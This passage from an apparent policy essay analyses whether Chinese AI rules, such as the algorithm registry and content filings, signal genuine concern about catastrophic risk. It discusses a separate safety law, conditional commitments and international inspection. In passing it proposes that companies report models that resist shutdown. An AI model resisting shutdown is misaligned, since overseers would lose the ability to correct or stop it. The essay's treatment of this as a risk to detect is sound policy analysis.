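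A second motive can also protect a rule from political change. Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists defend the same law for different reasons, so one group can sustain it after the other loses interest. If each of two groups has an independent 30 percent chance of losing its influence within five years, a rule that depends on one of them has a 70 percent chance of surviving that long. The chance is 91 percent if either group could sustain the rule alone, but 49 percent if the rule needs both. A rule that either group could sustain is therefore the most durable, but it is poor evidence of concern about risk, because the group with the other motive would have kept it anyway.

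Climate policy offers an example of this durability. Chan writes that Chinese talk of climate policy as a Western conspiracy stopped after 2011, when the government made clean technology a core part of its five-year plan, although he says censorship may have helped. It was hard to call a policy that built up Chinese industry a foreign plot. In the United States, by contrast, Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement again and rescinded carbon dioxide standards for cars within months of returning to office, according to Noema. The comparison is loose because China has no elections that could bring an opposition party to power, but industrial interests have helped its clean-energy policy last.

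Agencies can also reuse powers acquired for other purposes. The Carnegie Endowment calls tools such as China's algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, gives the clearest account of how the registry works in practice, based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms only required companies to file within ten working days of launching a service. The 2023 measures on generative AI refer to the same filing procedure, but regulators built a second, much stricter process alongside it. Companies must give officials test accounts before a public launch and may have to retrain a model several times to satisfy the regulator. One lawyer said that "practice started first" and that formal rules might follow.

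*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) examines how existing Chinese rules could be extended to catastrophic risks. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, in line with the highest tier in China's disaster relief plan. In a LessWrong post, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, one of the paper's co-authors argues more bluntly that if the government can make companies test for 31 kinds of forbidden or harmful content, it can make them write safety policies and test whether their models help with biological weapons.

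### Where the second motive runs out

The benefit gives a government reason to keep the restraint only if it can't have the benefit without it. If Beijing could continue to censor chatbots while dropping whatever slowed down AI development, it would lose nothing by abandoning restraint, and the penalty of 1.5 in the example would disappear. Chinese climate policy has the same weakness, because China can sell solar panels without closing coal plants.

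China's content rules already leave a gap of this kind by exempting research and development. According to Bit Wise, even among finished models, the strict filing process applies mainly to those the public can use, so companies may focus on business customers or launch abroad while they wait for approval. One Chinese news outlet counted 305 models as of May 2024, and about 45 percent of them had registered. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have meant to release them.

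The gap matters for the threshold. The chance of restraint rose to 0.75 only because the rule held back half of the unconcerned governments. If the rule delays public chatbots but not the development of stronger systems, it keeps almost none of those governments from developing them, and the chance falls back to 0.51. The safety standards that Chinese officials have promised for AI's whole life cycle may cover more. But *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), AiSeek's summary of news reports, gives no date for them, and a standard for development could still concern mostly training data and political content.

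A government may also loosen a rule for reasons unrelated to risk. In spring 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China relaxed its security assessments for companies sending data abroad, partly because it couldn't keep up with the applications. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the agency was also struggling with AI filings and was considering keeping the thorough process only for a smaller number of high-risk models. That August the agency's head promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' costs. Washington relaxed its limits on chip sales when it could take a share of the revenue. A rival that had relied on either government's rule would have had to reconsider, even if neither government had changed its view of catastrophic risk.

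The data-export case also shows that shared capacity has limits. An overloaded agency would have little time to assess dangerous capabilities, and expertise in political content doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a model could help make a pathogen. A Chinese government worried about these capabilities would still have to hire experts in them.

### Making the motive easier to read

A government that wants foreigners to recognise its concern about catastrophic risk can put its rules on that risk in a separate statute. Censors and protected industries would have little reason to campaign for a law that covered only weapons and loss of control. In the earlier calculations, a rule that other motives would produce only 5 percent of the time raised an observer's belief that the government was concerned to 0.84. That is above the two-thirds threshold even if every unconcerned government races.

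*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches about safety seriously while Chinese companies have worse safety practices than their American rivals. It suggests that a binding Chinese law at least as strong as California's SB 53 might help bring Washington back to negotiations. The "basic, comprehensive" AI law that Chinese officials have promised would be harder to interpret, because it would combine clauses on loss of control with measures on growth and employment.

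A law that serves only one purpose, however, has fewer defenders, and a later government can repeal it without disturbing anything else. To reduce that risk, a government could pass a separate safety law but have it enforced by an agency that already has staff, test accounts and other duties. Foreign observers could then infer the motive from the law, and the agency would have an interest in keeping the law.

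The law would be more convincing if its duties fell on the country's own leading companies and included diagnostic provisions, such as a duty to report models that resist shutdown. The LessWrong post, from late 2025, says none of China's leading AI companies had published a safety policy, and that DeepSeek had released the weights of its v3.2 model without any documented safety testing. A legal duty to publish safety policies and test results would therefore require a visible change. Foreign analysts could read the documents and see whether companies delayed any models because of them.

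A government could also write the law to take effect only when a rival adopts an equivalent one. *The Manhattan Trap* recommends conditional commitments of this kind as a way to build confidence. A concerned government with stag hunt preferences would give up nothing it wanted, because it would rather hold back if its rival did. An unconcerned government would give up its chance to race alone, so it would have more reason to refuse. However, the promise works only if each side can tell whether the other is keeping it.

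Outside inspection would help with that, and it would also lower the confidence a government needs to hold back. Suppose inspectors could detect a racing rival early enough for the other government to catch up, so that holding back alone was worth 1 instead of 0. The threshold would fall from two thirds to one half, as in the second row of the payoff table. A belief of 0.51 would then be just enough, even though the government would know no more about its rival's motive than before.

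Inspectors would have to show that the known systems comply and that no powerful system exists in secret, two requirements that Patell and Guest discuss for a promise not to use AI against other states. The tools for checking known systems are still immature, and ruling out secret ones might require tracking much of a country's computing power. A refusal to admit inspectors would be weak evidence of bad intentions, since even a sincere government would worry about spies and stolen technology.

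Neither government has gone nearly that far. The Straits Times reports that China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has advocated, though Chinese standards let developers commission outside safety assessments. The AI incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could eventually give each some evidence about the other's conduct, but *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes China's one-page summit statement as light on details. In November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither side has explained how this will work, so an inspector would have nothing to check yet.
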